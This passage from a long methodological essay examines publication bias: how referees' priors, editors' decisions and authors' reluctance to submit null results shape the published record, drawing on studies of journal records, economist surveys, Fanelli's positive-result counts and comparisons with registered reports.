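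The worked example supports him up to a point. Among 100 such studies, the referee would expect about 21 to be contrary and 79 to be agreeable. Ten of the 21 contrary studies would be flawed, so looking for errors in one of them has nearly a 50% chance of being useful, compared with about 13% for an agreeable study. However, a flawed study is as likely to agree with the referee as not, so ten of the agreeable studies would also be flawed. A referee who checks only the contrary studies will miss these ten, half of all the flawed ones, and is about to recommend them.

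Selective checking also makes the referee's list of faults misleading. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs and judge them to be weaker. If a referee spends three hours on one paper and 30 minutes on another, the first will probably have the longer list of faults even if the papers are equally good, as Mahoney's accidental typing error illustrates. The faults are real, but the difference in their number mostly reflects the time spent. A referee who knows they have checked one paper harder should treat the apparently clean one as unchecked. Referees could also decide how long to spend on a paper, or work through a fixed list of checks, before reading the results.

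### Many referees with the same prior

The referees of one paper often share a view of the subject because they have read the same literature. Suppose three referees each hold the beliefs in the worked example, and each tells the editor that the contrary study is probably not as sound as it looks. If the editor treats these as three independent warnings, he or she will lower the probability that the study is sound from 0.8 to about 0.08. The correct figure is still 0.53, however many referees agree, because their warnings all come from the same result and the same prior.

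Referees and readers can apply the same prior twice to an unexpected result. A journal's readers mostly know the field, so they will be suspicious of the result whether or not a referee was. If the referee keeps the paper out for being unexpected, the field's prior has already filtered the evidence, and readers then use the same prior to interpret the little that gets through. Referees are most useful for assessing the study itself, which readers can't do from their prior alone.

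Hahn and Harris take comfort from Olsson's simulation, but it is less reassuring for researchers who rely on journals. Olsson's agents could be wrong about one another and still find the truth, partly because they also got information directly from the world. These researchers have less of this protection, because the people whose priors are in question control much of what they read.

Suppose that a hypothesis is false, although everyone in the field gives it a probability of 0.9. With the same figures as before, about 86 of every 100 studies will contradict it and 14 will support it, so the field would correct itself very quickly if every study were published. But if journals publish all 14 supporting studies and less than one in six of the contrary ones, the published record will favour the false hypothesis, and readers who take the record at face value will become more confident in it.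 Each referee may still have had a defensible doubt about the paper they reviewed. Referees alone would have to be very strict to produce such a record, but authors who don't submit because they expect rejection would skew it in the same way.

### Whether surprising results are worth more to readers

A referee might accept all of this and still prefer significant results on the grounds that readers learn more from them. This argument is about how useful a result is, not whether it is true, and economists have worked out when the argument holds.

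Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, assume that journal space is scarce and that publishing is meant to help the public make a decision, such as whether to fund a programme. Under those assumptions, journals should publish the results that change people's beliefs enough to justify the space.

In the simplest version of this model, readers expect an effect of size *m*, the study estimates *x*, and afterwards readers expect

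*m* + *w*(*x* − *m*)

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the study is precise and the readers were unsure. The value of publishing depends on how far the estimate is from what readers expected, not on how far it is from zero. Suppose readers are about as uncertain as the study is imprecise, so that *w* is one half, and the study has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

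| Readers expected | Study finds | Statistically significant? | Readers now expect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 6 points | Yes | 6 points | 0 |
| 6 points | 0 points | No | 3 points | 3 |
| 0 points | 6 points | Yes | 3 points | 3 |
| 0 points | 0 points | No | 0 points | 0 |

The usual preference for significant results matches the model only when readers expected no effect. When they expected a large one, the null result is the one worth publishing, because they learn nothing new from a significant result. Economists surveyed by Chopra and colleagues expected journals to do the opposite. They thought a null result was less likely to be published when experts had forecast a large effect.

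In the model, surprising results therefore have the advantage, which is the reverse of a confirmation preference. Doubts about a surprising study's soundness reduce this advantage but don't remove it. In the worked example, the contrary result shifted belief in the hypothesis by 0.31, even after allowing for a possible flaw in the study, while the agreeable result shifted it by only 0.08. Referees who reject the contrary study because they doubt it are rejecting the one that would have changed readers' beliefs nearly four times as much. The exception is an almost certain hypothesis, such as that telepathy doesn't exist, for which neither result would change a reasonable reader's belief enough to matter.

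Frankel and Kasy add two qualifications. When more studies are on the way, a precise null result can be worth publishing even if everyone expected it, because it stops people from overreacting to a later fluke. And selecting results by what they show, even for good reasons, makes the usual statistics misleading. Suppose a treatment does nothing, readers expect it to do nothing, and journals publish only estimates that are significantly different from zero. Every published 95% confidence interval will then exclude the true effect. For readers to take p-values and confidence intervals at face value, journals can't select on results at all, although they may select on the design, as Frankel and Kasy note in a 2018 draft of the paper. Kasy (2021) argues that publishing has several legitimate goals and that reformers should say which one they have in mind.

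If a journal followed the model, authors who knew this would have a reason to look for surprising results, by p-hacking if necessary, just as they now have a reason to look for significant ones. Readers should then trust surprising papers less, which would make those papers less valuable.

In *On Statistical Non-Significance*, a 2018 working paper published in final form in 2020, the economist Alberto Abadie argues that when samples are large and there is no particular reason to think an effect is exactly zero, readers often learn very little from the mere fact that a result was significant and a lot from the fact that it was not.

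This is because nearly every study in such cases will be significant. If readers expected a significant result with a probability of 0.9, learning that it was significant can't make any effect size more than 1.11 times as probable as before (1 ÷ 0.9), while learning that it was not significant can make some effect sizes up to ten times as probable (1 ÷ 0.1). Readers who see the estimate and its standard error learn more in both cases, so Abadie's argument applies most directly to people who only check whether a result is significant.

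Abadie's conclusion is compatible with the earlier finding that null results are less trustworthy than significant ones, because the two depend on different assumptions. In the table of 200 studies, half of the hypotheses were false and 42.5% of the studies were significant, so a significant result was slightly more surprising than a null one. With the same power and significance threshold, a null result is more surprising when over 60% of the tested hypotheses are true. Researchers who say they test only well-founded hypotheses ought to be more interested in their null results than in their positive results.

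This doesn't make every null result valuable. *Two Kinds of Nothing* (2026) argues that finance research is strict about false positives but rarely checks whether its claims of "no effect" are informative. How strongly the data support such a claim depends on which other effects they rule out. An estimate of zero with a standard error of 1 point rules out any effect much bigger than 2 points, which may be enough to settle a policy question. The same estimate with a standard error of 10 points is compatible with a gain or loss of 15 points, so it should hardly change anyone's mind.

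## Where positive results are selected: authors, editors or referees

In the experiments with fabricated manuscripts, every null result reached a referee. In ordinary publishing many don't, because the author never writes the study up or an editor rejects it without review. To find out where null results drop out, researchers persuaded journals to open their records and followed real manuscripts from submission to decision.

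### Acceptance rates at medical journals

Olson, Rennie and colleagues (2002), in *Publication bias in editorial decision making*, followed 745 reports of controlled trials submitted to the medical journal *JAMA* between 1996 and 1999. They counted a trial as positive if it found a statistically significant difference on its main outcome. The journal published 20.4% of the positive manuscripts and 15.0% of the negative ones, so a positive manuscript was 1.36 times as likely to be published (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.88). After they adjusted for the quality and other features of the trials, the odds of acceptance (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) were 1.30 times as high for positive manuscripts (0.87 to 1.96).

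Olson and her colleagues found no statistically significant difference in publication rates between positive and negative manuscripts, which later writers shortened to "no difference". The doctor Ben Goldacre cited the study in his book *Bad Pharma* as evidence that journals "seem blameless". This mistakenly treats a null result as proof of no effect. If the true rates were the ones observed, a negative manuscript would be about a quarter less likely to be published than a positive one, and a study of this size would detect that gap only about half the time.

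Three later studies did the same at other journals. Lee, Boyd and colleagues (2006), in *Predictors of publication*, examined 1,107 manuscripts of many kinds submitted to the *BMJ*, *The Lancet* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Okike and colleagues examined 855 submissions to *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*. van Lent, Overbeke and Out (2014), in *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias*, selected 472 randomised drug trials from nearly 16,000 manuscripts at the *BMJ* and seven specialist journals.

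| Study | Positive manuscripts accepted | Other manuscripts accepted | Adjusted odds ratio for positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 20.4% | 15.0% | 1.30 (0.87–1.96) |
| Lee and colleagues | about 4.9% | about 6.5% | 0.83 (0.34–1.96) |
| Okike and colleagues | 21.3% | 23.0% | 1.09 (0.74–1.61) |
| van Lent and colleagues | 20.9% | 20.5% | 1.00 (0.61–1.66) |

Okike and colleagues reported an adjusted ratio of 0.92. Their unadjusted ratio compared non-positive manuscripts with positive ones, and the adjusted ratio presumably did too, so the table shows the inverse of 0.92.

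None of these studies found a clear advantage for positive results, but none could rule out a sizeable one. The interval for Lee and colleagues is especially wide because the three journals accepted only about seven manuscripts with null results. Few such manuscripts were submitted, as 87% of the submissions with a statistical test reported a significant result.

Van Lent and colleagues also separated editors' decisions before review from journals' decisions after it. The journals rejected 47.0% of positive trials and 46.5% of negative ones without sending them to referees. Of the trials that went to referees, the journals accepted 40% of the positive and 38% of the negative. Among individual journals, *Annals of the Rheumatic Diseases* accepted 25 of 37 positive trials and 8 of 19 negative ones, while the *BMJ* accepted a slightly larger share of negative trials. With groups this small and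 eight journals to compare, chance could explain both differences.

Journals that let outsiders examine their decisions may be unusually fair. Van Lent and colleagues approached six major general medical journals, and only the *BMJ* agreed. Most of the earlier studies followed manuscripts as they came in, so the editors may have known they were being watched.

Song and colleagues pooled the evidence in 2009 and got an odds ratio of 1.06 (interval 0.80 to 1.39) for the acceptance of positive versus null manuscripts. At a journal that accepts 20% of its null manuscripts, that interval would mean accepting 17% to 26% of the positive ones. The average advantage of a positive result at these journals is therefore probably small. That is hard to reconcile with the orthopaedic experiment, in which referees clearly favoured the positive version. Those referees reviewed for the journal studied by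 Okike and colleagues, who had told surgeons to submit their null results with confidence.

Most of the experiments found that referees prefer positive results, but not all did. According to van Lent and colleagues, Abbot and Ernst found in 1998 that referees were no more likely to recommend a fictitious manuscript when its results were positive. The conflict between most of the experiments and the journals' records still needs an explanation.

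### Equal acceptance rates with unequal bars

In *Misunderstanding publication bias* (2012), the medical statistician Stephen Senn argued that equal acceptance rates don't show that journals treat positive and null results equally, because authors decide which studies to submit. If authors expect journals to be harder on null results, they will submit only their best null studies, and journals may accept those as often as ordinary positive ones.

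Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among both positive and null studies. Referees accept a positive study if its quality is above 0.6, but a null study only if its quality is above 0.8. Authors know these thresholds only roughly, and submit positive studies above 0.4 and null studies above 0.7.

| | Positive studies | Null studies |
|---|---|---|
| Quality that referees demand | 0.6 | 0.8 |
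| Quality above which authors submit | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Share of all studies submitted | 60% | 30% |
| Share of submissions accepted | 67% | 67% |
| Share of all studies published | 40% | 20% |
| Average quality of submissions | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The journals accept two in three positive submissions and two in three null submissions, although they set a higher bar for null studies and a null study is only half as likely to be published as a positive one. Someone with only the journals' records would see no bias. If authors had submitted every null study above 0.4, as they did with positive ones, journals would have accepted one null submission in three, and the bias would have been obvious.

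The acceptance rates match only at some submission thresholds. If authors submitted only null studies with a quality above 0.6, journals would accept half of them, and if they submitted only those above 0.75, journals would accept 80%. A biased journal can therefore accept null submissions at a lower, equal or higher rate than positive ones, depending on how cautious authors are. Senn gives a reason to expect roughly equal rates, which is that authors stop submitting once the chance of acceptance falls below some level, and that level is the same for positive and null results. In his illustration it is 20%, which a positive study reaches at a quality of 46 out of 100 and a null study at 66. Even then the average rates may not match exactly, because they also depend on how many excellent studies of each kind there are.

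Comparing manuscripts of the same quality avoids this problem. In the example, referees accept every positive submission with quality between 0.7 and 0.8 and reject every null one in that range. But researchers can measure quality only crudely. Lee and colleagues scored the methods of only 123 manuscripts, using a 22-item scale, and found that better scores were associated with acceptance. Their odds ratio for significant results does not adjust for these scores. Van Lent and colleagues did not score quality, and acknowledged that Senn's objection might apply to their data.

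Senn's best evidence comes from Lynch and colleagues, who examined submissions to *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* in 2007. Positive and negative studies were about equally likely to be accepted (p = 0.410), but the negative ones had higher quality scores (p = 0.003), as Senn's argument predicts. However, van Lent and colleagues report that these scores were unrelated to acceptance. If referees didn't reward what the scores measured, the negative studies' higher scores don't show that they had to be better to be accepted.

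Other evidence is mixed. Van Lent and colleagues found that the negative trials in their sample were no larger than the positive ones and no more likely to involve several hospitals. At *JAMA*, the unadjusted odds ratio works out at about 1.45, and it fell to 1.30 when Olson and colleagues adjusted for quality and other features. It should have risen if the null submissions were better. The orthopaedic figures moved slightly the other way, as Senn would expect. He has shown that the records can't rule out referee bias, but the evidence that authors hold null studies to a higher standard before submitting them comes mostly from one surgical journal.

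Positive and null studies may also differ in quality before submission. Senn thinks good studies are more likely to be positive, presumably because they have more power. Chalmers and Dickersin (2013), in *Biased under-reporting of research reflects biased under-submission more than biased editorial rejection*, call this implausible and cite evidence on how the design of trials affects their results. Both could be right, since a large sample helps to detect a real benefit while poor blinding can produce a spurious one. Any such difference in quality makes acceptance rates even harder to compare.

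### One economics journal, stage by stage

In *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023) examined individual statistics inside papers at each stage of review, whereas the medical studies sorted whole papers into positive and negative. They studied papers submitted between 2013 and 2018 to the *Journal of Human Resources*, a well-regarded applied economics journal that accepts about 6% of submissions. They took all the accepted papers and a random sample of the rejected ones, kept those that used an experiment or something close to one, and recorded 20,206 test statistics from the main results tables.

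Their sample of 705 manuscripts includes each of the 162 accepted papers twice, once as first submitted and once as published. It contains 543 different papers, of which editors rejected 171 at the desk and another 210 after review.

Brodeur and colleagues looked for bunching, an excess of results just on the significant side of a threshold. If authors report whatever they find, p-values between 0.045 and 0.05 should be no more common than those between 0.04 and 0.045. An excess just under 0.05 suggests that someone adjusted analyses to make results significant or selected results that already were. Economists also use a weaker threshold of 0.10, and bunching can appear there too.

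When first submitted to the journal, the papers already had a hump in their test statistics around the significance thresholds, and 42% of the tests were significant at the 5% level. The journal's referees could not have caused this, because no one there had read the papers yet.

Rounding accounts for some of the pile-up. If a table gives an estimate as 0.020 and its standard error as 0.010, the ratio is exactly 2, just above the 1.96 that corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. Before rounding, the ratio could have been anything from 1.86 to 2.16. When Brodeur and colleagues corrected for this, nearly all their formal tests for p-hacking came out negative, although the shape of the distribution stayed much the same. Papers new to this journal may also have been submitted elsewhere before. Economists usually try higher-ranked journals first, so some authors may already have changed their analysis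 to satisfy an earlier referee.

To compare the stages, Brodeur and colleagues took only the results close to a significance threshold and measured how much more often they were significant in one group of papers than in another. The figures below are these differences in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets, adjusted for the editor, the research method and the authors' characteristics. The comparisons of referees' recommendations also adjust for who the referees were.

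| Comparison | 10% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Desk-rejected papers against those sent to referees | +11.9 (4.8) | +2.2 (4.7) |
| Weakly positive recommendation against "reject" | +3.9 (2.8) | +5.3 (3.1) |
| Strongly positive recommendation against "reject" | +4.6 (4.3) | +8.3 (5.0) |
| Accepted papers against all rejected papers | −1.3 (4.0) | 0.0 (3.9) |

Editors therefore removed some of the bunching at the 10% threshold. They may distrust papers whose results barely pass it, or weak papers may contain more such results. Brodeur and colleagues can't fully separate the two explanations, but there is no sign that editors favoured barely significant results when deciding which papers to desk-reject.

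Referees leaned the other way. Papers they liked had more results just past the 5% threshold than papers they wanted to reject. Both gaps are significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence that referees favor such results is marginal. It is more believable because most of the experiments point in the same direction, and they could hold the paper fixed, which Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge they could not do.

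After revision, the accepted papers contained about as many barely significant results as before, and overall the accepted and rejected papers looked alike. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that peer review neither worsens nor fixes the problem. That is the best reading of their figures, but the standard error is 3.9 points, so the figures would also fit a net effect of nearly eight points in either direction, about as large as the gap they attribute to referees.

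Their comparison also gives little evidence about clear null results. The window around the 5% threshold covers p-values from about 0.02 to 0.10, so it would detect a referee who prefers 0.04 to 0.06 but not one who dismisses a paper because its p-value is 0.6. Atkinson, Furlong and Wampold's consulting editors treated a near miss as harshly as a clear null, which suggests that referees who penalize one also penalize the other, but economists may behave differently.

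Brodeur and colleagues searched for the rejected papers and found that 59% had appeared in other journals. If journals generally rejected null results, the papers that never appeared should have had a smaller share of significant results than those that did. Their share was 10 points higher at the 5% threshold (standard error 4.5) but about seven points lower at the 10% threshold. So there is little evidence that authors submitted many null papers that every journal rejected. If null results are missing from economics, most were probably never submitted.

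### What economists say they do with null results

In early 2021 Brodeur and colleagues sent an anonymous survey to 561 economists who had published in one of 25 leading journals in 2018, and 143 completed it. Over the previous five years, 30% had stopped a study after finding a null result and 27% had held back a paper for that reason. Just under half had reported only some of the outcomes they had explored. About a quarter had changed a hypothesis to fit the results, and 17% had excluded or recategorised data after seeing how this affected the results.

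These are probably underestimates, since people don't like to admit such things even anonymously. The survey also reached only economists who had recently published in a good journal, so it missed anyone whose null results had kept them out.

The economists rated the importance of statistical significance to editors and referees at 8 out of 10 on average. Those who rated it higher were more likely to have dropped or withheld a null result, by about eight percentage points for each additional point (p = 0.02). This would be expected if authors were responding to referees, but economists who had abandoned a project may also be more inclined to blame the journals.

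Brodeur and colleagues write that many economists "falsely" believe that editors and referees strongly prefer significant results. "Falsely" is too strong, because the referees in their own study seem to have had some preference for significant results. And if authors withhold null papers that would have been rejected, we can't tell from the submitted papers how a typical null paper would have fared. The economists surveyed by Chopra and colleagues, who expected null results to be harder to publish, may have been close to right.

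In the survey, economists with more publications, and those who had published in a top-five journal, seemed more likely to drop or withhold null results, although the estimates are imprecise. This goes against Senn, because if the best researchers withhold the most, the null papers journals receive could be worse than average. Perhaps successful economists have more promising projects waiting, so they are less willing to spend time writing up a null result.

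### Following studies from the grant onwards

Journals' records begin at submission, so they omit studies that authors abandoned earlier. Counting those studies requires a list drawn up before anyone knew the results. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used such a list from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers compete to run survey experiments on a representative sample of American adults. Referees review the proposals before any data are collected, and the programme requires adequate statistical power, so a null result is hard to dismiss as the product of a poor design.

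In a talk about the study, Franco and colleagues described tracing what became of the experiments run between 2002 and 2012. They searched researchers' CVs and the web, then emailed more than 100 people whose experiments had left no published paper. They told these researchers that they were preparing a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of others) and asked for a short summary of the findings if there was no paper. They then classified each result as strong, mixed or null.

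Of 221 studies, those with strong results were 60 percentage points more likely to be written up than those with null results, and 40 points more likely to be published. *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, gives publication rates of about 60% and 20% respectively.

At least 20% of the null studies must have been written up, because 20% were published. At most 40% can have been, because the write-up rate for strong studies was 60 points higher and can't exceed 100%. So between half and all of the written-up null studies were published, compared with 60% to 75% of the written-up strong ones. At worst, the publication rate for written-up null studies was about 10 points lower, and it may have been higher. Nearly all of the gap in publication rates between null and strong studies therefore arose before any journal was involved.

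The classification may exaggerate the gap. Franco and colleagues relied on the researchers' own accounts, because they did not have the original proposals and couldn't tell which hypotheses the researchers had added later. A researcher who gave up on a project years ago may describe it in an email as having found nothing, when a more persistent colleague would have kept analysing the data, found an effect and published it as a strong result. Some studies may therefore count as null partly because their authors abandoned them. This probably doesn't account for most of the 60-point gap.

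Senn's objection applies here too. If authors wrote up only the null results they thought they could publish, those papers would be accepted about as often as papers with strong results, even if referees were biased. This means we can't infer why authors drop null results from the fact that they drop them before submission.

### Whether authors are anticipating referees

Chalmers and Dickersin accept that biased editors may contribute, but think that authors' failure to submit is the main cause. In surveys, investigators usually say they did not publish because they were "not interested" in the results, and few mention rejection by a journal. But authors who never submit a paper cannot report a rejection, and they may lose interest in a result partly because they guess that nobody will publish it. A researcher interviewed for *Stakeholder views on publication bias in health services research*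 said, "You would never ever send something non-significant to a top journal".

In his reply, Senn (2013), in *Authors are also reviewers*, set out the decision as a formula. An author should submit when

*P* × *R* > *C*

where *P* is the chance of acceptance, *R* is the reward for publishing and *C* is the cost of submitting. The author therefore needs a chance of at least *C*/*R*. If that ratio is the same for positive and null papers, authors will stop submitting at the same chance of acceptance, and journals will see similar acceptance rates however biased they are.

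Senn compares this to a large arthritis trial in which patients on low-dose aspirin had more heart trouble than the others, probably because people already at risk tend to take it. Experiments show that aspirin protects the heart. Similarly, null papers could do well at journals despite referees' bias because authors submit only the strong ones. Experiments would still reveal the bias because they give referees the same paper with different results. This would reconcile the orthopaedic experiment with Okike's records.

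Senn also points out that authors and referees are mostly the same people. If authors caused the whole problem, researchers would have to think their own null results not worth submitting, yet recommend publication when they referee similar papers by others. Senn finds this improbable. It is less strange than he suggests, because writing a paper takes weeks or months and refereeing one takes hours. A researcher could sensibly decide that a null result isn't worth two months of work and still welcome a colleague's paper reporting one.

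The formula also shows that authors may hold back null results even if referees are impartial. Suppose a published null result takes the same effort as a positive one but brings half the credit, in citations or with a hiring committee. An author who needs a 20% chance of acceptance to submit a positive paper would then need 40% for a null one. Authors would therefore hold back some null results, and those they did submit would be accepted more often than positive ones.

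How much of the withholding comes from authors anticipating referees depends on how large a penalty they expect. Chopra's economists put the chance of publication at about 43% for a null study and 57% for a significant one. By Senn's rule, a drop of that size changes the decision only for authors who were already close to giving up. If a positive paper would have been worth more than about a third above the effort it takes, the null version is still worth submitting. To produce a 60-point gap in writing up, well over half of the researchers would have to be in that narrow band. Chopra's respondents were economists imagining a named journal, and researchers in other fields may expect a much larger penalty. Even so, expected refereeing probably explains part of the withholding but not most of it. The rest more likely comes from the smaller rewards of a null result and authors' own loss of interest.

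### Data that could separate the two

*The role of results in deciding to publish* used an online survey to compare authors, referees and editors, because earlier research had mostly studied one group at a time. Asking people directly avoids the problem of missing papers, but it only shows what they say they would do, and referees who penalise null results may not know it.

A better test would change how referees treat null results and watch what authors do. In the worked example, suppose a journal told its referees to apply the bar of 0.6 to every study but didn't tell authors. Authors would still submit only the best 30% of null studies, and the journal would accept all of them. If the journal announced the change and authors believed it, they would submit 60% of their null studies, and the acceptance rate would return to two in three. If the announcement brought in hardly any more null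 papers, authors' expectations about referees could not have been the main reason they withheld them. But authors choose among many journals, so one journal's announcement might attract null papers that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The test would need a count of all the null studies in a field, of the kind that Franco and colleagues assembled.

Senn thinks the central question is what would happen to the unsubmitted studies if their authors did submit them. A funder with a list like the one Franco and colleagues used could test this by choosing unsubmitted studies at random and paying their authors to write them up and send them to journals. If referees rejected these far more often than equally well-designed studies with strong results, the authors had judged their chances correctly. If the papers did well, the authors had been too pessimistic or had never cared much about publishing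 them. The funder would need to record every submission and referee's report, because a list of published papers would not show how many journals had first rejected a null result.

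## How often published studies report positive results

Journals rarely share their records, so most researchers who study publication bias count how many published papers support the hypothesis they tested. Sterling's 1959 count covered only four psychology journals. Later counts cover most of science, and since 2013 psychologists have also been able to compare them with registered reports.

### One search phrase, 20 disciplines

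Fanelli (2010), in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, searched 10,837 journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". If a discipline had more than about 150 matching papers, he took a random sample of about 150. He then looked for the first hypothesis in each paper and recorded whether the authors thought their results supported it, counting both full and partial support as positive.

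Of the 2,434 papers, 84% reported positive results. The share was lowest in space science, at 70.2%, and highest in psychology and psychiatry, at 91.5%. After adjustment for papers with several hypotheses, the odds of a positive result were about five times as high in psychology and psychiatry, and in economics and business, as in space science.

Fanelli was testing the almost 200-year-old idea that the sciences form a hierarchy from "hard" to "soft". Researchers in softer fields have more freedom in how they collect and interpret data, so they should find what they expect more often. He pointed out that statistical power can't explain the pattern, because physicists and chemists usually have less noisy data than psychologists and so should report more positive results on power alone.

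Some fields did not fit the hierarchy, however. Physics and chemistry had more positive results than the general social sciences, and applied fields had high rates whether hard or soft. The search phrase may also have skewed the results, because sociologists might write "we tested the hypothesis" mainly when the test succeeded, and astronomers mainly when it failed. Fanelli could not rule this out but doubted that it explained the whole pattern. He also coded the papers himself, knowing which field each came from. An untrained assistant agreed with him on 18 of 20 papers, which suggests that his rules were clear.

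### Change over time and between countries

Fanelli, in *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (2012), extended the count to over 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007. The share reporting positive results rose from 70% to 86%, a relative increase of over 22%. The rise was steeper in the social sciences and some biomedical fields. American papers reported positive results less often than Asian papers, especially those from Japan, and more often than European papers, especially those from Britain.

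De Winter and Dodou (2015), in *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, re-analysed the data from his graphs and objected that the confidence intervals for the yearly increases in the three broad groups of sciences overlap. This objection is weak because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is significant. Positive results rose by 1.44 percentage points a year in the social sciences and 0.65 in the physical sciences, and a rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference.

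Their stronger objection is that the average rates of positive results over the whole period were almost the same, at 78.3% in the physical sciences, 80.1% in the biological sciences and 81.5% in the social sciences. Both findings can be right if the social sciences started lower, and on the fitted lines they did, rising from about 70% in 1991 to 93% in 2007 while the physical sciences rose from about 73% to 84%. The hierarchy may therefore be more a feature of the 2000s than a lasting difference between fields.

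De Winter and Dodou were also unconvinced by the differences between countries, which had p-values of 0.017 and 0.048. These came from a stepwise regression, which keeps or drops variables depending on how significant they are, so the p-values are lower than they should be. Fanelli also coded the papers from 2000 to 2007 before the older ones, so any shift in his standards between the two batches would look like a change in the papers themselves.

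De Winter and Dodou searched abstracts from 1990 to 2013 by computer and found that the trend depended on the search term. The share of papers reporting a p-value between 0.041 and 0.049 grew about tenfold, while the share reporting one between 0.051 and 0.059 grew less than fourfold. But "p > 0.05" became nearly five times as common, while "p < 0.05" grew by only 40%. They attribute part of the growth to questionable research practices and the rest to more quantitative research and more structured abstracts. Positive results are clearly very common, but it is much less clear that they are becoming more common.

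### Registered reports as a comparison

A high share of positive results doesn't prove bias, because researchers might simply be good at choosing hypotheses. Registered reports, which journals publish whatever the result, provide a comparison that earlier counts lacked.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 152 standard psychology articles with 71 registered reports in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the registered reports.

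Scheel had described the method in a 2019 talk, *Positive result rates in psychology*, when the counts were 142 and 68. She drew the standard articles at random from psychology and psychiatry journals of 2013 to 2018, using Fanelli's search phrase and coding rules. The registered reports came from a list kept by the Center for Open Science, a non-profit organisation that promotes the format. She preregistered the hypotheses and methods and set six percentage points as the smallest gap that would matter, and the gap she found was 53 points.

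Allen and Mehler (2019), in *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond*, counted every hypothesis in 113 registered reports from psychology and biomedicine. Of the 296 hypotheses, 60.5% were not supported, so only about 40% were positive. They had no sample of standard articles, and instead compared the 60.5% with published estimates that 5% to 20% of results in the ordinary literature are null. They first cited the wrong papers for those estimates, and a correction later named the right ones, including Fanelli's 2012 count. The result only partly confirms Scheel's figure, because both counts started from the Center for Open Science's list in late 2018 and must share many papers.

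The best-matched comparison is O’Mahony’s (2023) doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*. It paired each registered report with two standard articles from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible, and coded every hypothesis. Excluding papers with no identifiable hypothesis left 140 registered reports and 241 standard articles. On average, 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report had full or partial support, compared with 78% in a standard article. For full support alone, the averages were 35% and 62%.

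O'Mahony considers these results very similar to Scheel's. The registered reports agree closely, but the positive rate for standard articles is 18 points lower, and the gap between the two kinds of article is 32 points instead of 52. One possible reason is that journals that offer registered reports are stricter about all their articles. Only three journals in Scheel's sample published both kinds. Counting only the first hypothesis may matter too. Scheel and her colleagues suspected that researchers put their successes first in standard articles, but Fanelli had found that papers with several hypotheses were less likely to support the first one, perhaps because authors like to reject one idea before presenting a better one.

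### What else could explain the gap

Registered reports include far more replications than standard articles. In Scheel's early sample, 42 of the 68 registered reports repeated earlier work, and none of the standard articles did. Researchers often replicate findings they doubt, so replications should fail more often. In that sample, 36% of replications were positive, against 54% of original studies. The difference was not significant, but the groups were so small that the data fit anything from no difference to one of about 40 points. Allen and Mehler found a smaller difference in the same direction, with 34% of hypotheses supported in replications and 45.5% in new research. According to O'Mahony, excluding replications raises the positive share of registered reports in Scheel's final sample only to about 50%. Replications therefore account for about six points of the 52-point gap between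 registered reports and standard articles.

Another possibility is that researchers choose the format for risky ideas, because acceptance in advance protects them if the idea fails. No one has tested this directly. A direct test would require knowing how likely each hypothesis seemed before the study, for instance by asking experts to predict results from the methods sections of both kinds of paper.

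More careful researchers may also prefer registered reports. O'Mahony found few differences in the authors' seniority, location or numbers, which is mildly reassuring, although none of these shows how careful a researcher is. Matching by journal accounts for differences in editorial policy but not for differences between authors who publish in the same journal.

The coders in both comparisons also knew which papers were registered reports, and may have been more willing to count a vague result as positive in a standard article. In O'Mahony's sample, support was unclear for only 3% of the hypotheses in registered reports and 6% in standard articles, which limits how much this could have affected that comparison.

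### Putting the rates into the formula

The table shows what proportion of tested hypotheses would have to be true if only researchers' skill at choosing hypotheses and their sample sizes produced the published rates of positive results. The calculation uses the formula for the expected share of positive results, with a significance threshold of 0.05.

| Papers | Positive | True hypotheses needed at a power of 0.8 | True hypotheses needed at perfect power |
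|---|---|---|---|
| Space science | 70.2% | 87% | 69% |
| All disciplines | 84% | impossible | 83% |
| Psychology and psychiatry | 91.5% | impossible | 91% |
| Standard psychology articles, 2013–2018 | 96% | impossible | 96% |
| Registered reports in psychology | 44% | 52% | 41% |

The 44% rate of positive results in registered reports is close to the 42.5% expected if half the hypotheses are true and studies have a power of 0.8. Standard articles would need a power of 0.96 to reach their rate even if every hypothesis were true, and a higher power if some were false. Psychologists' studies typically have low power, so the gap can't be explained only by registered reports testing riskier questions. Haeffel (2022) calls the field's record "an extraordinary winning streak" in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*.

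However, the formula assumes one test per hypothesis, and the counts treat partial support as positive. If a true hypothesis gets two independent tests, each with a power of 0.8, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%. Counting partial support could therefore make the rate in standard reports possible at ordinary power, but only if nearly all the hypotheses were true. Registered reports were coded the same way, and only 44% were positive.

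Replications also suggest that the success rate of standard articles is too high. The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, mostly with large samples. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and the replications' effects were on average half as large as the originals'. Scheel found almost exactly the same success rate among registered reports that were replications.

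### Estimates that selection is modest

Suppose that standard articles and registered reports tested the same mixture of hypotheses with the same power. For selective publication alone to raise the share of positive results from 44% to 96%, a positive study would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one. Researchers who have tried to measure this ratio have found much smaller values.

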